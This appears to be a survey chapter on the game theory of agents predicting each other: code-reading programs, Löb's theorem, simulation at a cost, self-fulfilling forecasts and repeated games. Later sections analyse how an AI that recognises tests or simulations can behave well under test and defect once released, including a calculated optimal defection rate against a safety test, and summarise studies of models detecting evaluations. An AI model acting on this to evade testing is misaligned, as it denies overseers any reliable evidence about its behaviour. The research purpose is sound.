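The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's code with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. Two copies therefore cooperate and get 3 each. If Alice submits anything else, Bob's program defects and she gets at most 1, so neither designer gains by switching. There is no regress because the program only compares text.

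This equilibrium is fragile for the same reason. If Bob renames a variable or adds a comment, his program still follows the same rule, but the two programs no longer match and both defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer warn in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that this will happen if someone from a different community writes a slightly different version. Some agents may also be unable to use identical code. For example, if AI systems managed Conitzer and Oesterheld's two charitable funds, each might need code specific to its fund's causes.

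### Proving that the other program will cooperate

In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues proposed programs that respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses one such program, DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DupocBot searches for a formal proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proof system proves only true statements, so DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

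When DupocBot faces a copy of itself, each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, provided the length limit is large enough. Each program cooperates only if it finds such a proof, and no proof of limited length could follow that regress to the end. The proofs can avoid the regress because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955: if a proof system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P*", it can prove *P*.

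Let *P* be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy.

1. DupocBot's code makes it cooperate with its copy if it finds a proof of *P*. The system can check this from the code, so it can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P*".
2. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove *P*.
3. Both programs find the proof, and both cooperate.

Löb's theorem can seem to produce a conclusion without any support for it. Its proof uses a self-referential sentence *L*: "if *L* is provable, then *P*".

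1. Suppose *L* is provable. The system can then also prove that *L* is provable, by checking the proof. Combining this with *L* gives a proof of *P*. So if *L* is provable, *P* is provable.
2. By assumption, the system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P*". So if *L* is provable, *P* is true.
3. This is exactly what *L* states. The system can carry out the first two steps itself, so it has proved *L*.
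4. *L* is therefore provable, and from this and *L* itself the system derives *P*.

The proof has a fixed number of steps and doesn't require following the chain of predictions. It also works for two programs with different code, if *P* is the statement that both cooperate. The limit on proof length complicates the argument, but Andrew Critch proved a version of the theorem that accounts for it.

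Löb's theorem doesn't favour cooperation as such. CupodBot, the reverse of DupocBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more trusting than DupocBot's. The same argument applies with *P* as the statement that CupodBot defects against its copy, so both programs find a proof of defection. Cooperation and defection are both consistent with the agents' rules, and the outcome depends on which one the programs try to prove.

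When DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and gets 5, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0. Duclaux and colleagues prove this by a symmetry argument. They show that two programs always choose opposite acts if swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either one's code produces the other. DupocBot and CupodBot are related in this way, and DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

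A program that relies on proofs can fail to recognise a real cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot this search fails, so the program cooperates. But to predict this, DupocBot has to prove that the search will fail, and that proof may be longer than DupocBot's limit. Whether the proof fits within the limit depends on an unsolved problem in logic. In practice, searching through every proof up to the limit would also take far too long, and Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network.

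### Simulating with a small chance of stopping

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a much simpler program in 2019. With a small probability ε, it cooperates. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the simulated program's choice.

When the program plays against a copy of itself, each simulated program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise starts another simulation. The chance that this chain of simulations goes on for more than *n* levels is (1 − ε)^*n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. Its average length is 1/ε programs. If ε is 1%, that is 100 programs, and the chance of more than 1,000 is below 1 in 20,000. The last program cooperates, the one that simulated it copies that act, and so on back to the start, so two copies always cooperate and get 3 each.

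Against a program that always defects, the ε program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies the defection. It averages 1 − ε, and the defector averages 5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε. Unlike DupocBot, the ε program can lose to a defector, but only by a little. With ε at 1%, the averages are 0.99 and 1.04.

The designer who faces an ε program has to decide what to submit. Always defecting is worse than submitting a copy as long as 1 + 4ε is less than 3, so for any ε below 1/2. But a program that defects only some of the time can do better than a constant defector. Let *c* be the probability that the designer's program cooperates with the ε program. The simulation runs the same code on the same input with fresh random numbers, so the simulated program also cooperates with probability *c*, independently of what the real one does. The ε program then cooperates with probability *x* = ε + (1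 − ε)*c*, and the designer expects

3*cx* + 5(1 − *c*)*x* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *x*) = 1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)*c* − (1 − ε)*c*².

At *c* = 1 this payoff is 3. Its slope falls as *c* grows and is 1 − 3ε at *c* = 1, so if ε is at most 1/3, more cooperation always raises the payoff. A copy is then a best response, so two ε programs are in equilibrium. If ε is 0.4, a program that always defects gets only 2.6, but one that defects one time in six gets about 3.02, slightly more than the 3 a copy gets.

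The limit of 1/3 comes from comparing two effects of defecting with a small probability *q*. The designer gains 2 whenever her program defects against a cooperator, which adds 2*q* on average. She loses 3 whenever the ε program copies a simulated defection while her real program cooperates, which subtracts 3(1 − ε)*q*. The loss is at least as large as the gain when ε is 1/3 or less. If she got 7 instead of 5 for exploiting a cooperator, the gain would be 4*q* and would exceed the loss for every value of ε.

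The ε program responds the same way to any two programs that behave alike, and it can simulate a neural network that nobody understands. But in its original form it doesn't extend well to three players. If each program simulates each of the other two with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. That is more than one when ε is below 1/2, so the process may never end.

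Cooper and colleagues avoid endless regress by having each program draw the depth of its simulations before it starts. The program then passes altered random numbers to the programs it simulates, so that they draw smaller depths. This resembles a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. A program that draws depth 0 acts as if in the first round, while one that draws depth 3 simulates three earlier rounds and responds to what happened in them. In one of their three-player games, two players can each gain 5 by defecting. If a player defects with probability *q*, the other two usually detect it in their simulations and each reduce the defector's payoff by 3. On average the defector gains 5*q* and loses 6*q*(1 − ε), so defecting brings no net gain if ε is at most 1/6.

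### Many equilibria, good and bad

Simulation and proof can make cooperation an equilibrium, but many other equilibria remain, including one in which both programs always defect. Tennenholtz proved a general result, known as a folk theorem, about which payoffs are possible. A set of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium exactly when the players could reach it by choosing their acts independently, at random if necessary, and each player gets at least its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on it. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, the minimax payoff is 1, which a player gets by defecting. So Row always cooperating while Column defects half the time can be an equilibrium, with payoffs of 1.5 for Row and 4 for Column. Row's designer can't do better by switching programs, because Column's program would always defect against any other program.

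Tennenholtz's proof uses programs that compare code. Cooper and colleagues show that programs that simulate each other can support nearly the same range of outcomes, and some that require coordinated actions, if all the programs use the same random numbers. Without shared random numbers, they can't support some of these outcomes. In their example, three pirates can split 30 gold pieces equally, or one can run off with 14 and leave the others nothing. The other two can hold him to 9, but only if both hire a lawyer. Suppose he defects three-quarters of the time, and each of the others hires a lawyer if he defects in its own simulation. The simulations use separate random numbers, so both hire a lawyer only 9/16 of the time. The defector then gets 10.75 on average, more than the 10 he would get from an equal split.

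Giving agents more ways to predict each other doesn't tell them which equilibrium to choose. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Oesterheld said that more opportunities to reach good equilibria often mean more equilibria, which typically makes choosing one harder. He thought mutual cooperation is the natural choice in a symmetric game like the Prisoner's Dilemma. In an asymmetric game, different equilibria may favour different players.

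Something other than prediction might determine which equilibrium agents reach. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations drawn from a set of eight programs, including DupocBot, unconditional cooperators and constant defectors, in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. The result depends somewhat on which programs are available, since 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation with a set of ten programs.

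Whether the programs cooperate also depends on how much information they have about each other. In another version, each program received only partial information about which opponent it faced, and cooperated if it was confident enough that the opponent was one it would cooperate with. When programs required 80% confidence and the information removed 47% of their uncertainty, they defected against each other in every equilibrium. When it removed 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it.

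Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, find a similar threshold for agents that learn by small adjustments. Each agent has a single number that it can raise or lower. Its probability of cooperating depends on its own number plus γ times its partner's, so γ measures how strongly each agent responds to the other. Both start out cooperating about half the time, and each adjusts its number in whichever direction raises its own payoff. They move towards cooperation if

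γ > (*T* + *P* − *R* − *S*)/(*R* + *T* − *P* − *S*).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 3/7, which is own control (1.5) divided by partner control (3.5). An agent that raises its number loses 1.5 per unit increase in its own probability of cooperating and gains 3.5 per unit increase in its partner's.

The threshold describes only the initial direction of learning, and γ is fixed from outside. When Todorov and colleagues let neural networks learn how strongly to respond to each other, starting from no response, the networks did not reliably learn to cooperate.

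### Language models that write the programs

People have had to design almost all these programs by hand. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether large language models can read and write such programs. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% after they also replaced all other names with meaningless strings. The models were less accurate on strategies that use randomness. Because the partner always cooperated, the models could trace the code step by step without facing the regress.

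The researchers then had pairs of agents, all based on the model Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each agent wrote a new program ten times, and could read its opponent's previous program before each revision. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to use deception where it helped. The programs played the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and a game in which two players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour.

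All three types did best when paired with the agents told not to deceive. The deceptive agents exploited them to some extent but did not substantially outperform their opponents. In simulations of evolution based on the average payoffs, the plain payoff maximisers took over in the coin game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of non-deceptive agents and a population of deceptive ones were both stable, so the initial mix determined which type won.

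The programs mostly avoided the regress rather than solving it. The first set of programs analysed the opponent's code the most, and later sets did so much less. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple rules that reward or punish the opponent's earlier moves, similar to Tit for Tat, which copies the opponent's last move. One program for the coin game did simulate its opponent, but it assumed that the opponent would simply take the best immediate reward. Because each program played ten rounds, the threat of retaliation could produce cooperation without any code reading. The experiment shows that the models could write programs that respond to an opponent, but it is weaker evidence that transparency made them cooperate.

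### Forecasts that make themselves true

Agents that can't read each other's code may still see the same public forecast. A shared forecast also stops the regress, because each agent can consult it instead of working out what the others think. But the forecast can then change the behaviour it predicts, which researchers call performative prediction.

Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, study this in a game where each member of a group can contribute part of their money to prevent a shared disaster. In their simulations, contributing costs 20% of a member's money, and if too few contribute, there is a 40% chance that everyone loses everything. A member whose contribution would make the difference keeps 80% by contributing and 60% on average by holding back. Otherwise, holding back is better.

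Suppose a group of three needs two contributors, and everyone believes the forecast.

| Forecast | What the members do | Forecast correct? | Disaster prevented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | Nobody contributes | Yes | Not reliably |
| One contributes | Only the other two contribute | Wrong about everyone | Yes |
| Two contribute | The same two contribute | Yes | Yes |
| All contribute | Nobody contributes | Wrong about everyone | Not reliably |

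Two of these forecasts are self-fulfilling, one with a good result and one with a bad one. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer either. Two conditional cooperators face the same ambiguity.

In larger groups, trying to forecast accurately usually leads to the bad result, in which nobody contributes. Góis and colleagues consider a forecaster who predicts that everyone will do what they did last time. Unless the first forecast is at or just below the number of contributors needed, nobody thinks their own contribution will make the difference, so nobody contributes. The forecaster then predicts that nobody will contribute, and that forecast stays correct. They prove that if the first forecast is chosen at random, the chance of this outcome approaches 100% as the group grows.

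In a fuller version of the model, members compare the forecaster's record with their own expectations and update their trust by Bayes' rule, instead of believing every forecast. Suppose a member trusts the forecaster with probability 50% and thinks a neighbour is 80% likely to contribute, while the forecast is 10%. If the neighbour holds back, trust rises to 0.5 × 0.9/(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 82%. If the neighbour contributes, trust falls to 11%. A forecaster can therefore earn nearly complete trust by correctly predicting that nobody will contribute, even though that forecast keeps people from contributing.

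A forecaster who wants to prevent disasters may have to give up some of that trust. Góis and colleagues give the example of three agents in a row. Each agent's group consists of itself and its neighbours, and two-thirds of each group must contribute for the group to succeed. All three groups succeed only if everyone contributes, but the middle agent would rather let the other two contribute. To persuade it, the forecaster has to make partly wrong forecasts. The agent's trust then falls until the forecaster has to rebuild it, and the cycle repeats. In simulated networks of 20 agents, forecasters trained for accuracy produced very little cooperation unless a group needed only 20% or 30% of its members to contribute. Forecasters trained to help more groups succeed produced more cooperation, but their forecasts were less accurate.

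## Prediction that costs effort or can be wrong

In most of the last section's examples, one program could read another's code without spending time or money. Predicting a partner usually takes one or the other, so an agent has to decide whether the prediction is worth it. Kovařík and colleagues study this decision in what they call simulation games. They take any game between two agents and let one of them give up an amount *c* of its payoff to learn what the other will do, and then play a best response. The other agent knows about this option but can't tell whether its partner has used it.

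### The investment example

Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers an AI assistant that would manage the money and earn $50,000, which Alice and Bobble would split equally. But Bobble might have instructed the AI to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. Alice stands to gain $25,000 or lose $100,000, so her trust threshold is 80%. Bobble would get more by stealing, so Alice declines the offer and neither gains anything.

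Bobble then shares part of the AI's source code. Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and find out what it will do. Each cell lists Alice's payoff first, then Bobble's.

| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

If the simulation shows cooperation, Alice hands over the money and gets 25 − 7 = 18. If it shows theft, she walks out and loses only the 7.

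In one equilibrium of this game, Bobble defects 7% of the time, while Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly with probability 1/6. An agent mixes two options only if it expects the same payoff from both, so there is one condition to check for each agent.

Let *d* be the probability that Bobble defects. Alice expects 25(1 − *d*) − 100*d* = 25 − 125*d* from trusting blindly and 25(1 − *d*) − 7 = 18 − 25*d* from simulating. These are equal when 100*d* = 7, or *d* = 7%. Both options then give her 16.25, which is better than the 0 she would get by walking out.

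Let *s* be the probability that Alice simulates. Bobble gets 25 if it cooperates, because Alice then hands over the money whether or not she simulates. If it defects, it gets 150 when she trusts blindly and 0 when she simulates, for an average of 150(1 − *s*). The two payoffs are equal when 1 − *s* = 25/150 = 1/6, which means *s* = 5/6.

Alice therefore gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000, where both would otherwise have got nothing. Alice makes $23,250 from honest dealings, but spends $5,830 on programmers and loses $1,170 to theft. Bobble steals the money in about 1.2% of dealings, because Alice catches five attempts out of six.

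The option to simulate makes trust possible here but doesn't guarantee it, because there is also a worse kind of equilibrium, in which Bobble defects at least 72% of the time and Alice walks out without simulating. Even at 72%, simulating would bring her only 0.28 × 25 − 7 = 0.

### Why some betrayal survives

If Bobble never defected, Alice would have no reason to pay the programmer. She would trust Bobble without checking and save 7, and Bobble could then steal 150 instead of earning 25. If Bobble defected more than 7% of the time, Alice would always simulate, and Bobble would do better to cooperate. A simulation saves Alice 100 whenever Bobble would have robbed her, so it is worth 100*d* to her, where *d* is the probability that Bobble defects. For Alice to simulate only some of the time, this value must equal the cost of 7, which happens when Bobble defects 7% of the time. Kovařík and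 colleagues prove that the same equality holds in every simulation game.

One might expect Alice to simulate more often as simulation gets cheaper, but she doesn't. The table shows the better equilibrium at several costs.

| Cost of simulating | Alice simulates | Bobble defects | Alice's payoff | Bobble's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/6 | 1% | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 5/6 | 7% | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 5/6 | 15% | 6.25 | 25 |
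| above 20 | never | at least 20% | 0 | 0 |

Alice has to simulate at the rate that keeps Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. That rate doesn't depend on the programmer's fee, which isn't part of Bobble's payoffs, but it does depend on how much Bobble gains from theft. If theft brought Bobble 50 instead of 150, Alice would simulate only half the time. Bobble's rate of defection has to keep Alice indifferent, so it falls in proportion to the fee. In general, as the cost of simulation changes, the simulator's probabilities stay fixed and the simulated agent's change linearly, except at a finite number of costs, such as 20 in this example, where the equilibrium changes abruptly.

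Bobble gains a lot from bringing the cost of simulation below 20, which gives it a reason to share its code. It gains nothing from further reductions, which benefit only Alice. Alice would simulate every time only if someone paid her to, making the cost negative. Bobble would then always cooperate, and the equilibrium in which Alice walks out would disappear.

### Who gains from simulation

The investment example is what Kovařík and colleagues call a generalised trust game. A game is in this class if making the agent who might be simulated choose a move first, in full view of the other, would leave both better off than in any equilibrium of the original game. In the example, Bobble would then cooperate, and both would get 25 instead of 0. If the cost of simulation is low enough, every generalised trust game, apart from some with ties between the simulator's best responses, has an equilibrium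 with simulation that is better for both agents than any equilibrium without it.

In a zero-sum game, only the simulator can gain, as in the earlier number-guessing game. In Matching Pennies, if simulating costs *c* per round and *c* is less than 1, Row simulates every round and earns 1 − *c*, while Column loses 1. Both would average 0 without simulation, so simulation leaves them worse off together by *c* per round.

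Both agents can lose if their cooperation depends on privacy, as in the earlier startup example. Stealing the second partner's money would raise the first partner's payoff from 100 to 200, so the partnership fails if learning the password costs less than 100. As in the Commitment Game, the option to predict can also harm the agent who has it.

In some games, both agents do best when simulation takes some effort, but not so much that it is never used. Kovařík and colleagues construct a game in which the bargain is unfair to the simulator if it never simulates, and unfair to the other agent if the simulator always does. Either agent can refuse to play, so they can both profit only when simulation takes an intermediate amount of effort.

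### When only the probabilities are predictable

Alice's programmer could foresee exactly what the AI would do, including the result of any random choice. This is called pure-strategy simulation. But a program may use random numbers that nobody outside can predict. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies mixed-strategy simulation, which reveals the program's probabilities but not the result of the draw. Against a program that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, a pure-strategy simulator wins every time, while a mixed-strategy simulator learns nothing useful.

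Their main example is the Trust Game with its usual payoffs. Each player gets 20 if the trustee honours trust, while betrayal gives the truster −100 and the trustee 100. The trustee acts through a program, which the truster can simulate at a cost of 2. With pure-strategy simulation, the calculation from the investment example gives an equilibrium in which the trustee betrays 2% of the time and the truster simulates 80% of the time. The truster's expected payoff is then 17.6 and the trustee's is 20.

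With mixed-strategy simulation this equilibrium disappears. A trustee about to submit a program that always honours trust would do better with one that honours it 99% of the time, because a truster who sees that figure will still deal. The same reasoning applies at 98%, 97% and so on. At 102/120, or 85%, the truster only just recovers the simulation cost of 2. But it has already spent that by the time it sees the program, so it will still deal as long as dealing is better than walking out. The trustee can therefore lower the rate to the trust threshold of 100/120, or 83.3%.

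At that point the truster expects 0 from dealing, and −2 once we count the effort of simulating, so it never simulates. The trustee then has no reason to honour trust, and the truster refuses to deal. A pure-strategy simulator avoids this problem because it predicts each betrayal, so the trustee can't profit from an occasional one.

The earlier example of partial commitment worked because the truster could see the trustee's probabilities without giving up any payoff. The average gain of 0.8 wouldn't make up for a simulation that reduced the truster's payoff by 2.

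Kovařík and colleagues prove that mixed-strategy simulation can't make both agents better off in any game where the simulated agent sees the simulator's move before replying and never chooses a reply when another would be better for both. Such an agent can respond harshly to every move except the one it wants, and leave the simulator with no more than it could have guaranteed itself anyway. The simulator then has nothing to gain from spending effort on a forecast.

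### How partial trust restores the benefit

The truster can get around this if it has a safer way of dealing and the trustee's program can't tell whether the truster has chosen it. For example, the truster might secretly register the business in a country with higher taxes and more secure banks. It would then earn less from an honest trustee but lose less if the trustee cheated. Each cell gives the truster's payoff, then the trustee's.

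| | Truster trusts fully | Truster trusts partially | Truster walks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee honours | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Trustee betrays | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

If the program honours trust with probability *p*, the truster expects 20*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 120*p* − 100 from full trust and 10*p* − 25(1 − *p*) = 35*p* − 25 from partial trust. Full trust is at least as good when

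120*p* − 100 ≥ 35*p* − 25,

which simplifies to *p* ≥ 75/85, or about 88.2%.

A trustee who expects a simulation will no longer lower its probability of cooperating to 83.3%. At 88.2%, the truster still chooses full trust if it settles ties in the trustee's favour, and the trustee gets 29.4. Just below 88.2%, the truster switches to partial trust and the trustee gets only 11.8. Even at 71.4% (25/35), the lowest probability at which partial trust is worthwhile, the trustee would get only 14.3. So it stops at 88.2%, which leaves the truster with an expected surplus of 5.9 from dealing with the trustee. The truster can use that surplus to pay for a simulation.

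In equilibrium, the trustee usually submits the 88.2% program but sometimes submits one that always betrays. The truster either simulates or chooses partial trust without simulating. Against the 88.2% program, both options give the truster the same payoff, apart from the simulation cost *c*. Against the program that always betrays, simulating saves the truster 25. The truster is therefore indifferent between its options when the trustee submits that program with probability *c*/25, or 8% if *c* is 2. The trustee is indifferent between its programs when the truster simulates with probability 9/29, or about 31%. The truster then gets about 3.4 and the trustee about 17.2, instead of 0 each.

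Partial trust helps because the truster risks 2.5 for each 1 it could gain, compared with 5 under full trust. If partial trust only halved every payoff, it would have the same threshold as full trust, and the trustee could still lower its cooperation to 83.3%. Kovařík and colleagues extend the result to games with many levels of trust, provided the trustee gains enough from being fully trusted.

Mixed-strategy simulation can also help when the agents have to agree on a project before the truster decides whether to trust. The trustee may usually submit a program for the truster's favourite project but sometimes submit one for its own favourite. The truster can then learn which project to choose by simulating the program, so simulation is worth the effort even if trusting the program brings little gain.

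Hidden randomness helps in the startup example. If the second partner's program draws the password at random when it needs one, a simulator can learn that the partner is an honest colleague without learning the password. By adding a password to the partial trust game, Kovařík and colleagues construct a game in which mixed-strategy simulation makes both agents better off and pure-strategy simulation does not.

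### Why it is hard to say in general whether simulation helps

We could work out these examples by hand because each has only a few options. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, for games in general, it is NP-hard to determine whether mixed-strategy simulation creates an equilibrium better than all the existing ones. This is true whether "better" means better for both agents, for one of them, or in total. A fast method that worked for every game could also be used to quickly solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

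The proof uses games in which simulation certainly makes a good outcome possible, but it is hard to determine whether the agents could have reached an equally good outcome without it. The difficulty therefore comes from the original game as much as from the simulation. The result concerns the worst cases, and many games are easy. For pure-strategy simulation at a low cost, when all payoffs in the table are different, the time needed to find every equilibrium grows linearly with the size of the table.

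### What the models assume

Both models assume that the simulator plays a best response to whatever it learns, which rules out threats. If the truster in the Trust Game could bind itself to simulate every program and refuse any that honours trust less than 95% of the time, the trustee would submit a 95% program. The truster would then get 14 − 2 = 12 without any option of partial trust. But the trustee knows that a truster who can't bind itself would still deal with an 84% program after seeing one, so the threat wouldn't work.

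The simulator must also have examined the agent it will actually deal with. Kovařík and colleagues point out that the other party might supply fake source code or change the code after sharing it. It might also be unwilling to share code that contains trade secrets.

A third assumption is that simulations are never wrong. In the investment example, suppose the programmer's report is wrong with probability *e*, whether Bobble is going to cooperate or defect. Even if Alice always buys a report and acts on it, Bobble gets 25(1 − *e*) on average by cooperating and 150*e* by defecting, so it cooperates only if *e* is below 25/175, or 1/7. If the reports are right less than about 86% of the time, they can't deter theft at any price, and Alice walks out.

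With an error rate of 10%, there is still an equilibrium with trust. Bobble defects about 10.3% of the time, Alice simulates about 94% of the time, and they gain 12.2 and 22.6. A cheaper forecast doesn't change how often Alice simulates, but a less accurate one makes her simulate more often, because each simulation deters Bobble less. In the "oracle games" of Young and Belmonte, which Kovařík and colleagues cite, a player can pay more for a better chance of learning the other's move.

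### Agents that recognise the simulation

The models also assume that the simulated agent can't tell that someone is simulating it, or at least can't react. An agent that can do both can behave well in every simulation and betray its partner in reality. Alice would pay 7 to watch the AI cooperate and then lose 100. Once she understood this, she would walk out, and Bobble would miss out on the 25 it could have earned honestly.

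Even imperfect recognition can do this damage. Suppose an AI with instructions to steal recognises a simulation with probability *t* and then pretends to cooperate. If Alice always simulates, Bobble expects 150*t* from defecting and 25 from cooperating, so cooperation breaks down when *t* is above 1/6. Below that, Alice has to simulate more often than before. For example, when *t* is 10%, she simulates about 93% of the time and Bobble defects 7.8% of the time.

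Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, add that the agent must forget whether it has already acted in a simulation. An agent that remembers passing the test could infer that it is now in the real world. They mention Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests, as a real product that behaved differently under test. The software did no strategic reasoning of its own.

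In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) work out how an AI's ability to recognise a safety test affects the test. In their example, a company puts an AI coding assistant through 1,000 tests and releases it for 10,000 uses only if it never produces deliberately insecure code in the tests. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI is misaligned, meaning here that it prefers to write insecure code once released.

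If a misaligned AI wrote insecure code at a fixed rate of 1%, passing every test would reduce the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But a strategic AI would choose its rate. Suppose it can't tell tests from real use, and values only the insecure code it gets into real use. If it writes insecure code with probability *q* each time, it passes every test with probability (1 − *q*)^1,000 and, once released, writes insecure code 10,000*q* times on average. The product of the two is largest when *q* is 1/1,001. The AI then passes about 37% of the time and, if released, writes insecure code about 10 times on average. So the test catches most such AIs and limits how much insecure code the rest write.

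If the AI can always recognise a test, it complies in all 1,000 tests and defects in all 10,000 uses. An aligned AI would also pass every test, so the result gives the company no information about which kind it has.

An AI that only occasionally gets clues about whether it is being tested has a more complicated choice. If real use often contains something no test could contain, the AI can comply whenever it is unsure and wait for a clear sign of real use, which lets it pass any number of tests. If instead the tests often contain signs that they are tests, an input without clues is probably real. The AI may then defect on such inputs, and it will sometimes be wrong and get caught. So the company has to consider what real use reveals as well as how realistic the tests are. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues suggest that it could also restrict the inputs the AI receives after release so that they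 match the tests.

### How well AI systems recognise tests

Current language models have some of this ability. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of AI systems, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each was. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each company's family of models, the newest did best.

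These scores show that the models can recognise tests when asked, but they don't show that the models act on that recognition. However, Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal signals of test recognition, and its behaviour on safety tests changed as a result. According to the AAP press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can tell evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

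An evaluator can't rely on a model to mention that it has recognised a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models whose internal workings are open to researchers and found signals in all six that separated evaluation prompts from real ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers on an honesty test contained no sign that it suspected a test. They also report that one outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

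If a model recognises that it is in a simulation or a test, forecasts based on its behaviour there can be wrong in either direction. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examines how an Anthropic model behaved in a security incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, and tests that model and others in simulated environments. A model may misbehave more than it would in reality if it realises its surroundings are simulated, because nothing it does there has consequences, or less if it realises someone is testing its alignment. In their written reasoning, the models often described the same services as real at one point and simulated at another, so it is hard to say which way an evaluator should correct the results.

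## Learning to predict a partner over repeated dealings

An agent that can't inspect its partner, or can't trust the result of a test, can still learn from earlier dealings. The partner's past choices are evidence about what it will do next, and the prospect of more dealings gives it a reason to keep behaving the same way. Without that reason, a good record is weak evidence. For example, a borrower who has repaid £11 every month may still steal from the lender once a single theft is worth more to him than future loans.

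### How patient the agents must be

Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and after each round there is a probability δ that they will play another. Column cooperates until Row defects, and from then on defects forever. If Row always cooperates, it expects

*R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − δ).

If Row defects now, it gets *T* once and *P* in every later round, which comes to

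*T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when *R* ≥ (1 − δ)*T* + δ*P*, or

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this patience threshold is 2/4, or 1/2. At that value the agents expect one more round on average, and the 2 points Row would lose in that round equal the 2 points it gains by defecting now. The same formula applies if the agents are certain to meet again but care about each round δ times as much as the one before.

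Row may not know that Column follows this rule. Suppose Row thinks Column follows it with probability *p* and otherwise always defects. If Row cooperates in the first round, it loses *L* = *P* − *S* = 1 if Column always defects. If Column follows the rule and δ is 0.9, Row gains *G* = 30 − 14 = 16, so the trust threshold is 1/17, or about 6%. If δ is 0.6, *G* is 1 and the threshold is 1/2. In a single round *G* was negative, so defecting was better whatever Row predicted. In these repeated games, Row's best choice depends on its prediction, as it does in the Stag Hunt.

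Tit for Tat retaliates more mildly, so it requires more patience. A partner can defect, cooperate during one round of retaliation, and then defect again. This earns 5 and 0 in alternate rounds, and steady cooperation does at least as well only if δ is at least (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*), or 2/3.

### The folk theorem, end dates and errors

Patient agents can sustain many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. If two agents are patient enough, the repeated game has an equilibrium that gives them any chosen average payoffs, provided that some pattern of play produces those payoffs and each agent gets more than its minimax payoff. The agents follow the pattern, and if either departs from it, the other holds it to its minimax payoff for long enough to make the departure unprofitable. Game theorists call this result the folk theorem because they knew it before anyone published a proof. Tennenholtz's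 theorem about programs that read each other's code is its counterpart for a single round.

Lopsided bargains are therefore possible here too. If Column retaliates permanently against any defection, Row will keep cooperating while Column defects every second round, as long as δ is at least 0.84. Constant defection also remains an equilibrium. An agent can't tell from the payoffs alone which pattern its partner is following, so it has to look at the partner's past actions. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, take the main lesson of the theorem to be that players need enough information about each other's past actions to base their own actions on it.

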